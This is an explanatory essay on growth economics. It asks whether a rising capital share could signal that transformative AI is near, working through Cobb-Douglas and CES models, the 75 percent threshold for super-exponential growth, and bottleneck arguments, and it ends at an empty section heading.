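# Is explosive growth from AI near? Capital shares as a test

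## What is being asked, and what a capital share is

Income per person in the world's richest countries has grown by about 2 percent a year for roughly 150 years. Some economists think that artificial intelligence (AI) could push growth to rates that no large economy has ever reached. They usually mean transformative AI, which is AI that affects the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If such a change were a decade or two away, would there be signs of it in today's economic statistics? One possible sign is the capital share, the part of income that goes to the owners of machines, buildings and software. In several standard models, growth speeds up without limit once that share is high enough.

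The United States usually stands in for the frontier, the countries with the highest incomes and the most advanced technology. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, traced inflation-adjusted American output per person from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. Growth averaged 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007, with a fast stretch after the Second World War and a slow one from 1973 to 1995. Income per person fell by nearly a fifth in four years during the Great Depression, yet by 1939 the economy was passing its old peak.

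This steadiness makes technical progress a poor warning sign on its own. According to Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a desktop computer now holds about 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet people are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. Electric light, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet also seem not to have changed the long-run growth rate, according to the same essay, as quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). Perhaps the economy needed all of them just to keep growing at 2 percent. Jones still thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up growth, with delays wherever people remain necessary. So far, American output per hour is growing at its average rate since 1947. It rose 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of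 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

### Who gets the income

A small bakery sells $500,000 of bread a year and spends $200,000 on flour, electricity and packaging. The other $300,000 is the value it adds. The bakers and shop staff receive $180,000 of this as wages. The remaining $120,000 goes to capital, which here means the ovens, the van and the fittings. It covers interest to the bank, the replacement of worn-out equipment, and profit for the owner. The bakery's labour share of value added is therefore 60 percent and its capital share is 40 percent. Ground rent, if the bakery paid any, would form a third share. That share is small across the economy; Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, cite an estimate of under 5 percent for all natural resources.

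Now suppose the owner installs a production line and lays off a third of the staff, while sales stay the same. Wages fall to $120,000, the income from equipment rises to $180,000, and the capital share rises to 60 percent. If machines took over work this way in every industry, the national capital share would rise too.

For most of the twentieth century it hardly moved. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed six regularities of modern growth, which Jones and Romer (2010), in *The New Kaldor Facts*, restate:

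- Output per worker grows at a sustained rate.
- Capital per worker does so too.
- The return on capital is stable.
- The ratio of capital to output is stable.
- Capital and labour take stable shares of national income.
- Fast-growing countries differ appreciably in how fast they grow.

Economists still build growth models to reproduce the first five. The fifth has held up less well since 2000. In the American data Jones used in 2015, capital's share averaged 34.2 percent from 1948 to 2000 and had reached 38.7 percent by 2012, and he could not tell whether the rise would last. Labour's share has kept falling since then. The Tribune puts it at 53.0 percent of business output outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) had first put the previous quarter at 52.8 percent, so the last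 decimal is unreliable.) The other 47 percent includes more than capital's share, such as taxes on production.

Trammell and Korinek treat steady growth and a steady labour share as two regularities that AI would probably end together. If machines were close enough substitutes for workers to drive growth by themselves, growth would accelerate sharply, and labour's share would fall towards zero as the number of machines grew.

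### Exponential, super-exponential and explosive growth

An economy grows exponentially when it adds the same percentage every year. It grows super-exponentially when the percentage itself keeps rising without limit. Explosive growth, as Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines it, means that world output grows by more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the recent rate. Starting from an output of 100:

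| Kind of growth | Yearly rate | Output over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 100, 102, 104, 106, 108 |
| Super-exponential | 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, and so on upward | 100, 102, 105, 109, 115 |
| Explosive (and exponential) | 35%, 35%, 35%, 35% | 100, 135, 182, 246, 332 |

Super-exponential growth is different from explosive growth. An economy that grew by 35 percent every year would be explosive without being super-exponential. If its growth rate instead started at 3 percent and rose by a hundredth of a percentage point each year, growth would be super-exponential but would take 2,700 years to become explosive. So even if a condition for super-exponential growth is met, we can't tell when growth will become explosive without knowing how quickly the growth rate rises. In the models relevant here, Davidson expects growth to become explosive a few decades after it becomes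 super-exponential.

Super-exponential growth also need not make output infinite in a finite time. If the growth rate rises by one percentage point a year, output eventually becomes enormous but is finite at every date. Output does become infinite, after 64 years, if it doubles in 32 years, then in 16, then in 8, and so on. Critics sometimes dismiss all models of super-exponential growth because some of them reach infinity. Davidson replies that any model stops applying somewhere short of physical limits, and that some models of accelerating growth never reach infinity.

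Neither kind of growth looks likely from the last 150 years alone, but a longer record suggests otherwise. In the data Davidson uses, growth of world output first passed 0.03 percent a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. Extrapolating that series gives 30 percent a year within decades, while extrapolating the American series gives 2 percent a year per person indefinitely. The older numbers are very uncertain, but the two extrapolations differ so much that choosing between them requires an explanation of why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating.

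### Inputs that grow with output

The usual account begins by distinguishing inputs that are accumulable, meaning that more output leads to more of them, from inputs that are not. Capital is accumulable because a society that produces more can set aside more for machines and buildings. Land is not, and today neither is the number of workers.

Capital alone cannot keep growth going in an economy that depends on workers. In Davidson's example, the first laptops make people more productive, but if factories kept making them, there would eventually be nobody left to use the next one. Each addition of capital raises output by less than the one before (diminishing returns), so the growth from reinvesting output in more capital gradually stops.

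Ideas are different because many people can use the same idea at once. Economists call such goods nonrival. Jones and Romer give the example of making a right angle from a triangle with sides of three, four and five, which every carpenter in the world can do at the same time. A carpenter's tape measure, by contrast, can be used at only one building site at a time.

If a country doubles its factories and its workers, it can run a copy of everything it already does. Output doubles without any new ideas, because the copies can use the old ones. If the country also doubles its stock of ideas, each factory becomes more productive and output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns. If all of these inputs are accumulable, growth speeds up. By the time the inputs have doubled, the output available for adding to them has more than doubled, so the next doubling takes less time, unless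 new ideas become harder to find so quickly that they cancel the gain.

For most of history, people were an accumulable input too. More food allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food, so growth could accelerate, though very slowly at first. From about 1880, this loop broke in the richer countries. Birth rates fell although incomes were rising, and extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. With only capital and ideas still responding to output, growth stopped accelerating and settled near 2 percent. Machines that could do all human work would close the loop again, because a society could use extra output to build more machine workers, which would find more ideas and so raise output further.

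As evidence for this story, Davidson cites work by the economist Michael Kremer on five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago, ranging from Eurasia to Flinders Island, off Tasmania. By 1500, their ranking by technology exactly matched their ranking by initial population, as the theory predicts. But five cases is a small sample, and Eurasia may have led because it started with better plants and animals to domesticate. Most papers on growth over the very long run stress a single structural change around the Industrial Revolution rather than a smooth acceleration. Research may also have become harder in the twentieth century, which could have stopped the acceleration even without a change in birth rates. Davidson doubts this because, in the models he examined, growth would have kept accelerating if population had still responded to output, even with research as hard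 as it now seems to be.

A weaker form of the loop remains today. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) argues that the number of people searching for ideas worldwide limits how fast living standards can grow in the long run. If that is right, living standards will grow more slowly as population growth slows, unless machines also search for ideas.

### A formula for output

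To turn the story into a test, economists need a formula that links inputs to output. The most common one is the Cobb-Douglas production function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital and L is labour. The exponent α (alpha) measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is 0.4, A is 1, and capital and labour are both 100 units, output is 100. Doubling capital alone multiplies output by 2^0.4, which raises it to about 132. Doubling capital again raises output to about 174, so the second doubling adds about 42 units of output, compared with 32 for the first, but takes twice as much new capital. Doubling both capital and labour from their original 100 units gives 200, and doubling technology as well gives 400.

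The same example shows why α appears in the national accounts. In a competitive market, each machine earns what one more machine would add to output. With 100 machines and an output of 100, that is 0.4 units each, so together they earn 40 percent of output. With 200 machines, each earns only about 0.26, and together they earn about 53 out of 132, which is again 40 percent. Total machine earnings grow in proportion to output, so the capital share equals α however much capital there is. This is one reason the formula fits a century of stable shares.

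Using the capital share to measure α assumes that markets are competitive. But Jones and Romer note that in a world with ideas, some prices must exceed the cost of producing one more unit, or private firms would have little reason to pay for research. Some of the income recorded as capital income is then profit on ideas, so the capital share overstates α.

Goods are one half of the model. The other half is the production of knowledge, in which researchers work with laboratories, instruments and computers to raise A:

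New knowledge per year = A^φ × K^β × L^(1−β)

In this equation, K and L stand for the capital and labour that go into research. The exponent β (beta) plays the same role in research as α does in producing goods. If β is 0.4, twice as much equipment for the same number of researchers yields about 32 percent more new knowledge a year.

The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects how easy it is to discover more. A positive φ means that past discoveries make new ones easier, as a better microscope does, while a negative φ means that new discoveries get harder because earlier researchers made the easy ones. With φ at −2, for instance, doubling the stock of knowledge would cut the yield of the same research effort to a quarter. The lower φ is, the more accumulable inputs must contribute for growth to accelerate.

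In 2021 Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put numbers into a model of this kind. He found that growth becomes super-exponential once capital's share passes about 75 percent in producing both goods and knowledge. He gave the measured share as about 40 percent. This comparison, like the economist William Nordhaus's tests, made him think transformative AI less likely within 20 years, but not much less likely after that.

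## The condition for growth to accelerate without limit

Davidson adapted his model from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, in which Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that automation could make growth accelerate without limit while people still had work to do. In their model, this happens once machines do a large enough share of the work in factories and laboratories, and that share can be well below 100%.

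### Three equations

The model has one equation for goods, one for capital and one for knowledge. Goods come from the Cobb-Douglas function, with an exponent η (eta) on technology:

Y = A^η × K^α × L^(1−α)

People save a fixed fraction of output and turn it into new capital, while a fixed fraction of the existing capital wears out:

Yearly change in K = (saving rate × Y) − (depreciation rate × K)

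Capital and researchers then produce new knowledge:

Yearly change in A = A^φ × K^β × S^λ

Here S is the number of researchers, and λ (lambda) measures how much faster knowledge accumulates when there are more of them. The economists hold the numbers of workers and researchers constant to simplify the algebra. Steady growth in either would not change the threshold.

They read α as the fraction of tasks in goods production that machines do, and β as the same fraction in research. This reading comes from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which making anything takes many tasks, each done by either a person or a machine. If the tasks combine in a Cobb-Douglas production function, the exponent on capital equals the automated fraction. Automating more tasks therefore raises α or β.

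Davidson wanted a more conservative version, so he added a fixed input W, which stands for land and other natural resources, such as the yearly supply of sunlight:

Y = A^η × K^α × L^γ × W^(1−α−γ)

He added land to the knowledge equation in the same way. Land does not appear in the final condition because its quantity never changes, but it limits how high α can go. If 5 percent of income goes to landowners, α cannot exceed 0.95 even when machines do everything people now do.

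### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that technology doubles and η is 1. Output doubles at once with existing capital. People then save more, so capital grows and raises output again, though by less than the first time. That leads to more saving, and so on. Measured in doublings, the successive effects add up to 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1−α). If α is 0.4, the sum is 1.67, so doubling technology eventually multiplies capital by 2^1.67, or about 3.2.

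Trammell and Korinek get the same result in one step by assuming that capital stays proportional to output. Using ∝ for "is proportional to":

K ∝ A^η × K^α, so K ∝ A^(η/(1−α))

The growth rate of technology is its yearly change divided by its level. With a constant number of researchers, this gives:

Growth rate of A ∝ K^β × A^(φ−1)

Replacing K with the expression above leaves only technology on the right:

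Growth rate of A ∝ A^(ηβ/(1−α) − (1−φ))

Everything now depends on the sign of that last exponent. If it is positive, every advance in technology makes the next advance proportionally faster, and growth accelerates without limit. If it is negative, every advance slows the next one. So growth is super-exponential when

ηβ/(1−α) > 1−φ

The left side measures how much extra research an advance in technology eventually leads to through the capital it makes possible. The right side measures how much harder research becomes after the same advance. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) calls the left side divided by the right side the loop gain. When the loop gain is above 1, each advance in technology leads to a larger one.

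Davidson uses φ = −2. At that value, after technology doubles, keeping up the same percentage growth takes 2³ = 8 times as much research input. When α and β are both 0.4, capital rises 3.2-fold, which raises research input by a factor of 3.2^0.4, or 1.6, far short of 8. When both are 0.75, capital rises 16-fold, which raises research input by a factor of 16^0.75, exactly the 8 required.

The threshold exists because capital helps to produce knowledge. In Zeira's model, by contrast, technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of capital, and long-run growth per person is that rate divided by 1−α. Growth is therefore 1.67 times the rate of technical progress at α = 0.4 and 4 times at α = 0.75. Automation also raises growth in that model, but growth does not start to accelerate on its own at any α below 1.

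### The published proof and its correction

The short derivation finds the right threshold, but it isn't a proof, because it assumes that capital stays proportional to output. When growth accelerates, output rises faster than people can build new machines. Aghion and colleagues published a proof that avoids this assumption, but its last step is marked as wrong in an annotated copy of the chapter that Charles Jones has since posted. The margin note there credits Philip Trammell with finding the mistake and cites his correct proof of the same result.

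Jones later gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro as a test, and in January 2026 he posted its answer, which he describes as more elegant than anything he had found. It replaces capital and technology with two new variables, k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). Leaving out depreciation, the equations become:

Yearly change in k ∝ a^p, with p = η/(1−φ)

Yearly change in a ∝ k^q, with q = β/(1−α)

The change of variables removes the diminishing returns within each equation, so k now grows only because of a, and a only because of k. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that k eventually grows in proportion to a^((p+1)/(q+1)). The second equation then involves only a:

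Yearly change in a ∝ a^(q(p+1)/(q+1))

This exponent is greater than 1 exactly when p × q is greater than 1, which is the threshold condition rearranged. A quantity becomes infinite at a finite date if its yearly change is proportional to the quantity raised to a power greater than 1. If the power is 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Depreciation only delays that date, because it grows in proportion to k while the term that adds to k grows faster.

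### Why 75 percent

Davidson sets η to 1, which is a choice of units: he measures technology so that doubling it doubles output from the same capital and labour. His φ of −2 comes from American data on research effort and productivity. With these numbers the condition becomes

β/(1−α) > 3

He takes capital's share to be 40 percent in both activities, which makes the left side 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. The loop gain is then 0.22. If both activities have the same capital share s, the condition requires s/(1−s) > 3, so s must exceed 0.75.

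The result depends heavily on φ. Aghion and colleagues illustrate their theorem with α, β and φ all equal to 0.5, so growth explodes if η exceeds 0.5. With the same α and β but φ = −2, η would have to exceed 3. Their example shows that explosive growth is possible without full automation, but it was not meant to estimate how near explosive growth is.

Nothing requires the two shares to be equal, and 0.75 is only one point on a boundary. For each α, β must be greater than 3 × (1−α):

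| Capital's exponent in goods (α) | Exponent in research (β) must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.80 (impossible) |
| 0.60 | 1.20 (impossible) |
| 0.67 | 1.00 (the limit) |
| 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.87 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 |

Since β cannot exceed 1, automating research cannot meet the condition while α is 0.4. Even if machines did every research task, the left side would be only 1.67. With research fully automated, α would still have to exceed two thirds. By contrast, if machines did all the work outside research and land kept its 5 percent share, capital would need an exponent of only 0.15 in research to meet the condition. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that the resource share is too small for land to prevent runaway growth once production is fully automated.

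This asymmetry matters because many accounts of explosive growth begin with AI that automates research, perhaps years before robots can do most physical work. On Davidson's numbers, such AI would not make growth accelerate without limit while goods production stayed as it is. But Trammell and Korinek argue that automated research would bring forward the machines that automate everything else, making an otherwise temporary acceleration permanent. A national capital share would give little warning that research was being automated, since laboratories are a small part of the economy.

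### Growth on either side of the threshold

Below the threshold, the model settles into steady growth, at a rate that depends on how far away the threshold is. We can find that rate by leaving out land, setting both shares equal to s, and assuming that the numbers of workers and researchers both grow at rate n. If technology grows at rate h and output per person at rate g, then output grows at g + n, and on a steady path capital does too.

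The goods equation gives:

g + n = h + s(g + n) + (1−s)n, so h = (1−s)g

In the knowledge equation, h can stay constant only if research inputs grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of research. With φ = −2, that means:

3h = s(g + n) + (1−s)n, so 3h = sg + n

Putting the two together:

3(1−s)g = sg + n, so g = n/(3−4s)

The denominator is four times the distance between s and 0.75. Halving the distance therefore doubles growth per person. If the number of workers and researchers grows by 1 percent a year:

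| Capital's share in both activities | Long-run growth per person |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.7% a year |
| 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 0.575 | 1.4% |
| 0.6625 | 2.9% |
| 0.70 | 5.0% |
| 0.74 | 25% |

The growth rate in the first row is well below the 2 percent that the United States has achieved, mainly because the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population. Davidson cites growth accounting by the economists John Fernald and Charles Jones, who attribute 58 percent of growth since 1950 to the rising fraction of people doing research and another 20 percent to better education. The formula leaves out both because neither the research fraction nor education can rise forever. It is more useful here for showing how growth changes in proportion than for the growth rates themselves. Starting from today's capital shares, growth doubles by the time the shares reach 0.575 and doubles again by 0.6625.

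When the two shares differ, the formula becomes n/(3(1−α) − β). Trammell and Korinek work through a simpler case in which output is proportional to technology times labour, so α is zero. They find that fully automating research raises growth from n/3 to n/2, which matches the general formula. With α at 0.4, raising β from 0.4 to 1 increases growth by three quarters, from 0.71n to 1.25n. That would be a historic change, but far less than the tenfold rise that makes growth explosive.

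If capital shares climb gradually, growth should rise well before they reach the threshold, so it is hard to imagine reaching it without noticing. An economy with shares of 0.7 would tend toward growth seven times as fast as the same economy with shares of 0.4.

However, growth can stay flat even as the economy approaches the threshold, which is a good reason to measure the shares directly. Long-run growth in the formula is proportional to n, and population growth is slowing. If n halved while the shares rose from 0.4 to 0.575, growth would not change. If the numbers of workers and researchers stopped growing, output below the threshold would keep rising, but at an ever lower percentage rate.

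The model also converges slowly. With n at 1 percent, a gap between the actual rate of technical progress and its long-run rate takes more than 70 years to halve. Part of the effect of a higher α would come sooner, as capital builds up, but the table shows the long-run result, not what statisticians would measure ten years after the shares rose.

Growth can also temporarily exceed its long-run rate. Trammell and Korinek point out that automating research would allow heavy capital investment in it, causing a burst of rapid progress even if the long-run rate rose only modestly. They estimate that if software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of computing power has been doubling about every ten months. Information processing equipment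 takes less than 2 percent of American output, so research spending could grow a great deal before reaching other limits. An economy could therefore grow extraordinarily fast for a few decades without meeting the condition for super-exponential growth.

Just above the threshold, acceleration is slow. If both shares equal s and the workforce is constant, then once growth is fast enough that depreciation hardly matters, the growth rate rises in proportion to A^(4s−3), where A is the level of technology. At s = 0.8 the exponent is 0.2, so a further tenfold rise in the growth rate requires technology to improve 100,000-fold. At s = 0.9, a 46-fold improvement is enough. Davidson expects explosive growth within a few decades of the crossing, but an economy whose shares stopped rising at 0.76 could take far longer. The speed also depends on how fast the economy was already growing when the shares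 crossed the threshold.

### Accelerating growth with and without infinity

Aghion and colleagues call super-exponential growth a Type I explosion if output stays finite at every date, and a Type II explosion if output becomes infinite at some date. They note that writers on the "technological singularity" have meant different things by it. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge seems to have predicted Type II, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who dated the singularity to about 2045, seems to have meant Type I.

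Full automation of goods production gives a simple Type I case. Output becomes technology times capital, Y = A × K, and if technology improves at a fixed rate, output grows at

rate of technical progress + (saving rate × A) − depreciation rate

If A rises by 2 percent a year, the middle term doubles every 35 years. Growth eventually passes 30 percent, then 300 percent, but never becomes infinite.

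In the model with partial automation, by contrast, the corrected proof shows that growth becomes a Type II explosion once the shares cross the threshold, meaning that output becomes infinite in finite time. Nobody expects infinite output, so this prediction may discredit the threshold, or it may just be a side effect of the equations.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a good case that infinite output at a finite date is a side effect of the formula economists usually choose. His subject is AI systems that help to build better AI systems, but much of the mathematics applies to any feedback loop. Economists usually assume that the yearly change in a quantity A is proportional to some power of it, A^r. Growth is then exponential if r = 1, and A becomes infinite at a finite date if r is even slightly above 1. Other formulas allow growth between these two cases.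 If the yearly change is A × log(A), the growth rate is log(A), which itself grows exponentially, so A grows faster than exponentially but stays finite at every date.

That exception is narrow, as Ord says. His stronger argument is that each round of a feedback loop takes time, because people have to design, build, install and use a machine before it can contribute to the next one. Suppose that a quantity starts at 2 and each round adds the quantity's square. The sequence goes 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and the next number is over 3 million. If the quantity grew continuously by the same rule, it would reach infinity at a finite date. But if each round takes a year, the quantity is finite every year, because only finitely many rounds have happened.

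Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the rounds get shorter quickly enough. If they last two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years. But if they last a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time has no upper limit, so growth never reaches infinity, however much each round adds. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. He concludes that we should normally expect a strong feedback loop to produce super-exponential growth without a singularity.

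Factories and power stations surely have a minimum construction time, so his argument applies at least as well to the economy as to AI research. It rules out infinite growth, but the 75 percent threshold still matters. Past that threshold, each round of investment and discovery would yield proportionally more than the last, and growth could pass 30 percent a year long before construction time became the main constraint.

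Ord's paper argues that no measurement over a limited range can establish whether growth will accelerate forever, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at every future level of technology. Returns measured today could later weaken or strengthen. Ord still counts strong measured returns as some evidence for an explosion, but he warns that behaviour near the borderline is extremely sensitive to small differences and that the measurements are rough. Capital shares have the same problems. The difference between a share of 0.73 and one of 0.77 is smaller than the likely error, and either figure would show whether growth accelerates without limit only if the exponents stayed constant.

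### When a share can stand in for an exponent

The condition is about exponents, which economists must infer from data on payments. If markets are competitive and the production function is Cobb-Douglas, capital's share of income equals the exponent on capital in goods production. Aghion and colleagues show that with a more general function, capital's share still measures how strongly output responds to capital today. But that response can change as capital builds up, so today's share is a weaker guide to later growth.

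The argument is slightly different for research, because most new knowledge is never sold at a price that reflects its value. We only need to assume that laboratories choose the mix of equipment and people that produces the most knowledge for their budgets. Ignoring land, equipment's share of the budget is then β/(β+λ), which equals β if β and λ add up to 1.

The exponents on researchers and equipment may add up to less than 1. Twice as many researchers with twice as much equipment may make less than twice as many discoveries, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The budget share would then overstate β, but the threshold would not change. Trammell and Korinek note that the data behind φ = −2 identify only the returns to research effort divided by 1−φ, a ratio of about one third. If duplication halves the returns to research effort, 1−φ must be 1.5 instead of 3. Both sides of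 the condition halve, so the shares, if equal, must still exceed 0.75.

A harder problem is that the model fits history badly in one respect. Aghion and colleagues treat AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation, after the spinning jenny, the steam engine, electricity and computer chips. If α were the fraction of tasks that machines do, capital's share and the growth rate should both have risen throughout. For most of the twentieth century, neither did. One possible explanation, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones, so the automated fraction stays the same. In that case the condition would still hold, and a stable capital share would correctly indicate that the economy was getting no closer to the threshold.

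The other explanation is that tasks do not combine as the Cobb-Douglas function assumes, so capital's share can stay low even as machines take over nearly all tasks. Davidson puts only limited weight on a tipping point in the capital share because it does not carry over to a more general formula in which machines can be better or worse substitutes for workers. He still gives it some weight because the Cobb-Douglas function has described the last hundred years of growth fairly accurately.

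## How the answer changes with how well machines replace workers

The 75 percent threshold holds only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1, as it is in a Cobb-Douglas function. This elasticity measures how much firms change their mix of machines and workers when the relative price of the two changes. If wages rise by 10 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms use about 5 percent more capital per worker when σ is 0.5, 10 percent more when it is 1, and 15 percent more when it is 1.5.

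Economists let σ vary by using the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. For an economy in which capital starts with 40 percent of income, it is

Y = (0.4 × K^ρ + 0.6 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

As σ approaches 1, this turns into the Cobb-Douglas function. The table gives output for 100 workers and unchanging technology, with capital's share in brackets:

| Capital | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 1.5 |
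|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 (40%) | 100 (40%) | 100 (40%) |
| 200 | 125 (25%) | 132 (40%) | 135 (46%) |
| 1,000 | 156 (6%) | 251 (40%) | 312 (59%) |
| 10,000 | 166 (0.7%) | 631 (40%) | 1,483 (76%) |
| 100,000 | 167 (0.07%) | 1,585 (40%) | 9,734 (87%) |

The three economies are identical in the first row, so nobody could tell them apart from the capital share at a single date. After that they diverge. When capital per worker doubles at σ = 0.5, each machine's earnings relative to wages fall to a quarter of their previous level, so capital's total earnings relative to labour's fall by half. Output never exceeds 167, because there are too few workers to use the extra machines. At σ = 1.5, the same doubling reduces each machine's relative earnings only to 63 percent of their previous level, so capital's total earnings grow faster than wages and its share rises toward 100 percent.

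An elasticity (σ) above 1 removes the limit on output, but it doesn't necessarily start a boom. At σ = 1.5, one more machine adds 0.4 units of output at first and never less than 0.064. If people save too little of that added output to replace worn-out machines, capital stops growing until technology improves. Trammell and Korinek make a similar exception for machines too unproductive for their number to grow quickly. Nordhaus set σ at 1.25 in his model and also assumed that technology improves steadily.

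### Four combinations

Davidson puts CES functions into both halves of his model, with one σ for goods and another for knowledge. The exponents α and β then take on a new meaning. They now cover machines and workers together, with only land left out, so both are close to 1. In the long run, output depends on the scarcer input (labour) if σ is below 1, and on the more plentiful one (capital) if σ is above 1. Replacing the combined input with L or K and repeating the earlier derivation gives four conditions:

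| σ in goods | σ in knowledge | Growth is super-exponential if | With φ = −2 and η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Below 1 | φ > 1 | No |
| Above 1 | Below 1 | φ > 1 or α ≥ 1 | Only if land has no share |
| Below 1 | Above 1 | ηβ > 1−φ | No, because β would have to exceed 3 |
| Above 1 | Above 1 | ηβ/(1−α) > 1−φ | Yes: if α and β are 0.9, the left side is 9 and the right side is 3 |

If machines replace workers well only in goods production, growth depends on whether production needs land. If it doesn't, growth accelerates as technology improves, as in the fully automated economy described earlier. If it does, and landowners keep 5 percent of income, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technical progress under Trammell and Korinek's formula. Technical progress of 1 percent a year would then give growth of 20 percent a year, which would transform the economy even though it isn't super-exponential.

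Today's capital share appears in none of the four conditions. The answer depends on whether σ is above or below 1, and a share of 40 percent is compatible with either. Changes in the share are more informative than its level. If σ rose above 1 in goods production, capital's share would climb towards 95 percent as machines accumulated, passing 75 percent on the way.

A constant capital share is harder to interpret. Cobb-Douglas is one explanation, but Trammell and Korinek give another that works with σ below 1. If all technical progress makes workers more effective, as if there were more of them, capital grows at the same rate as this effective labour force. Neither input becomes scarcer relative to the other, so shares stay constant. They argue that firms have good reason to develop this kind of technology, since labour is the scarcer input.

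### When every task is essential

The CES function still treats the economy as one block in which machines replace people equally well everywhere. Aghion and colleagues' preferred model instead uses separate tasks, as Zeira's does, but makes them poor substitutes for each other (σ between them is below 1). The economy therefore needs every task.

Let b be the fraction of tasks that machines do. Machines spread evenly over those tasks, and workers over the rest. With σ = 0.5 and fixed technology, output is

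Y = 1 / (b²/K + (1−b)²/L)

Suppose that 200 machines do half the tasks and 100 workers do the other half. Output is 267 and capital's share is one third. If the number of machines rises tenfold, output rises only to 381 and capital's share drops below 5 percent. No number of machines could raise output above 400. If machines then take over half of the tasks that people still do, output rises to 1,103 and capital's share recovers to 31 percent. Workers can now concentrate on half as many tasks, so the ceiling on output rises from 400 to 1,600.

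Capital's share thus depends on the balance between two opposing effects. Automation raises it by giving machines more tasks, while the accumulation of machines lowers it by making what they produce cheaper. Economists call the second effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. Industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy as spending shifts to industries where productivity grows slowly.

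Aghion and colleagues ran three simulations of automation. In one, machines start with no tasks and each year take over a constant fraction of those that people still do. The automated fraction approaches 100 percent, yet growth settles at a steady rate and capital's share of income levels off at about one third. Workers still earn the other two thirds or so because the tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

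At σ = 0.5, the formula for capital's long-run share in this simulation becomes

(growth rate + depreciation rate) / saving rate

If people save 21 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and growth is 2 percent, the share is one third. The formula leaves out the automated fraction, so a share of one third is no sign that machines do a third of the work. It does include the growth rate. With the same saving and depreciation, a share of 75 percent goes with growth of nearly 11 percent a year. In an economy like this, the capital share would confirm a boom that was already under way, without having predicted it. (If automation is too fast for investment to keep up, the share goes to 100 percent.)

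The second simulation is worse for the test. Technology also improves by 2 percent a year in other ways, and automation proceeds at just the pace that keeps capital's share constant for 150 years. Throughout that time growth accelerates. The reason is that with constant shares,

growth of output = rate of technical progress + b × growth of capital

In a Cobb-Douglas economy, capital's share would take the place of b. If capital kept pace with output, growth would be 4 percent with half the tasks automated and 10 percent with four fifths automated, even though capital's share in the national accounts would not change. Aghion and colleagues stress that automation would have to follow a very particular path to keep the share exactly constant. But the test would also fail if the share varied by a few points around 40 percent.

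The test can also give false alarms. In the third simulation, thirty years of automation alternate with thirty years without it, while other technology improves by 0.4 percent a year. This produces periods when capital's share is high and growth is slow, which Aghion and colleagues compare with the recent American experience. Depending on the parameters, the share may later rise or fall.

Trammell and Korinek describe another case in which the capital-share test would miss an acceleration. Suppose machines can build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still requires both people and machines, combined in a Cobb-Douglas production function. If the number of machines doubled every year and capital's exponent in consumer goods were 0.4, consumption would grow by 32 percent a year while labour's share stayed constant. They treat this as a special case because it requires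 σ to be exactly 1 in consumer goods. One of them has looked for early signs of such growth in the supply chains for robots and computers and found little.

### Slow tasks as a bottleneck

The task model gives economists their main theoretical reason to doubt explosive growth. If tasks are essential, output depends on the ones that are hardest to improve. In the CES example with σ = 0.5, even an infinite supply of machines raised output by only two thirds. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have become only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits.

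The same argument applies to research. If people must still do some research tasks, a single round of automation raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. Continuing automation has a lasting effect on growth, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. With φ = −2 and σ = 0.5, automating 3 percent of the remaining research tasks each year would sustain technical progress at 2 percent a year with no increase in the number of researchers.

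So a bottleneck restrains growth only while it stays the same size. Davidson adds that firms may be able to reorganise work to avoid tasks machines cannot do. New tasks have kept people working so far, but Trammell and Korinek argue that this cannot last forever. People have a finite set of mental and physical abilities, and machines that matched all of them could also do any new human task.

Physical limits are a stronger objection, because they would remain even after full automation. If some essential process could never improve much, growth would eventually slow, however capable the machines were. But output might grow many times over first, so we can infer little from these limits about the next few decades.

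### What past data show about σ

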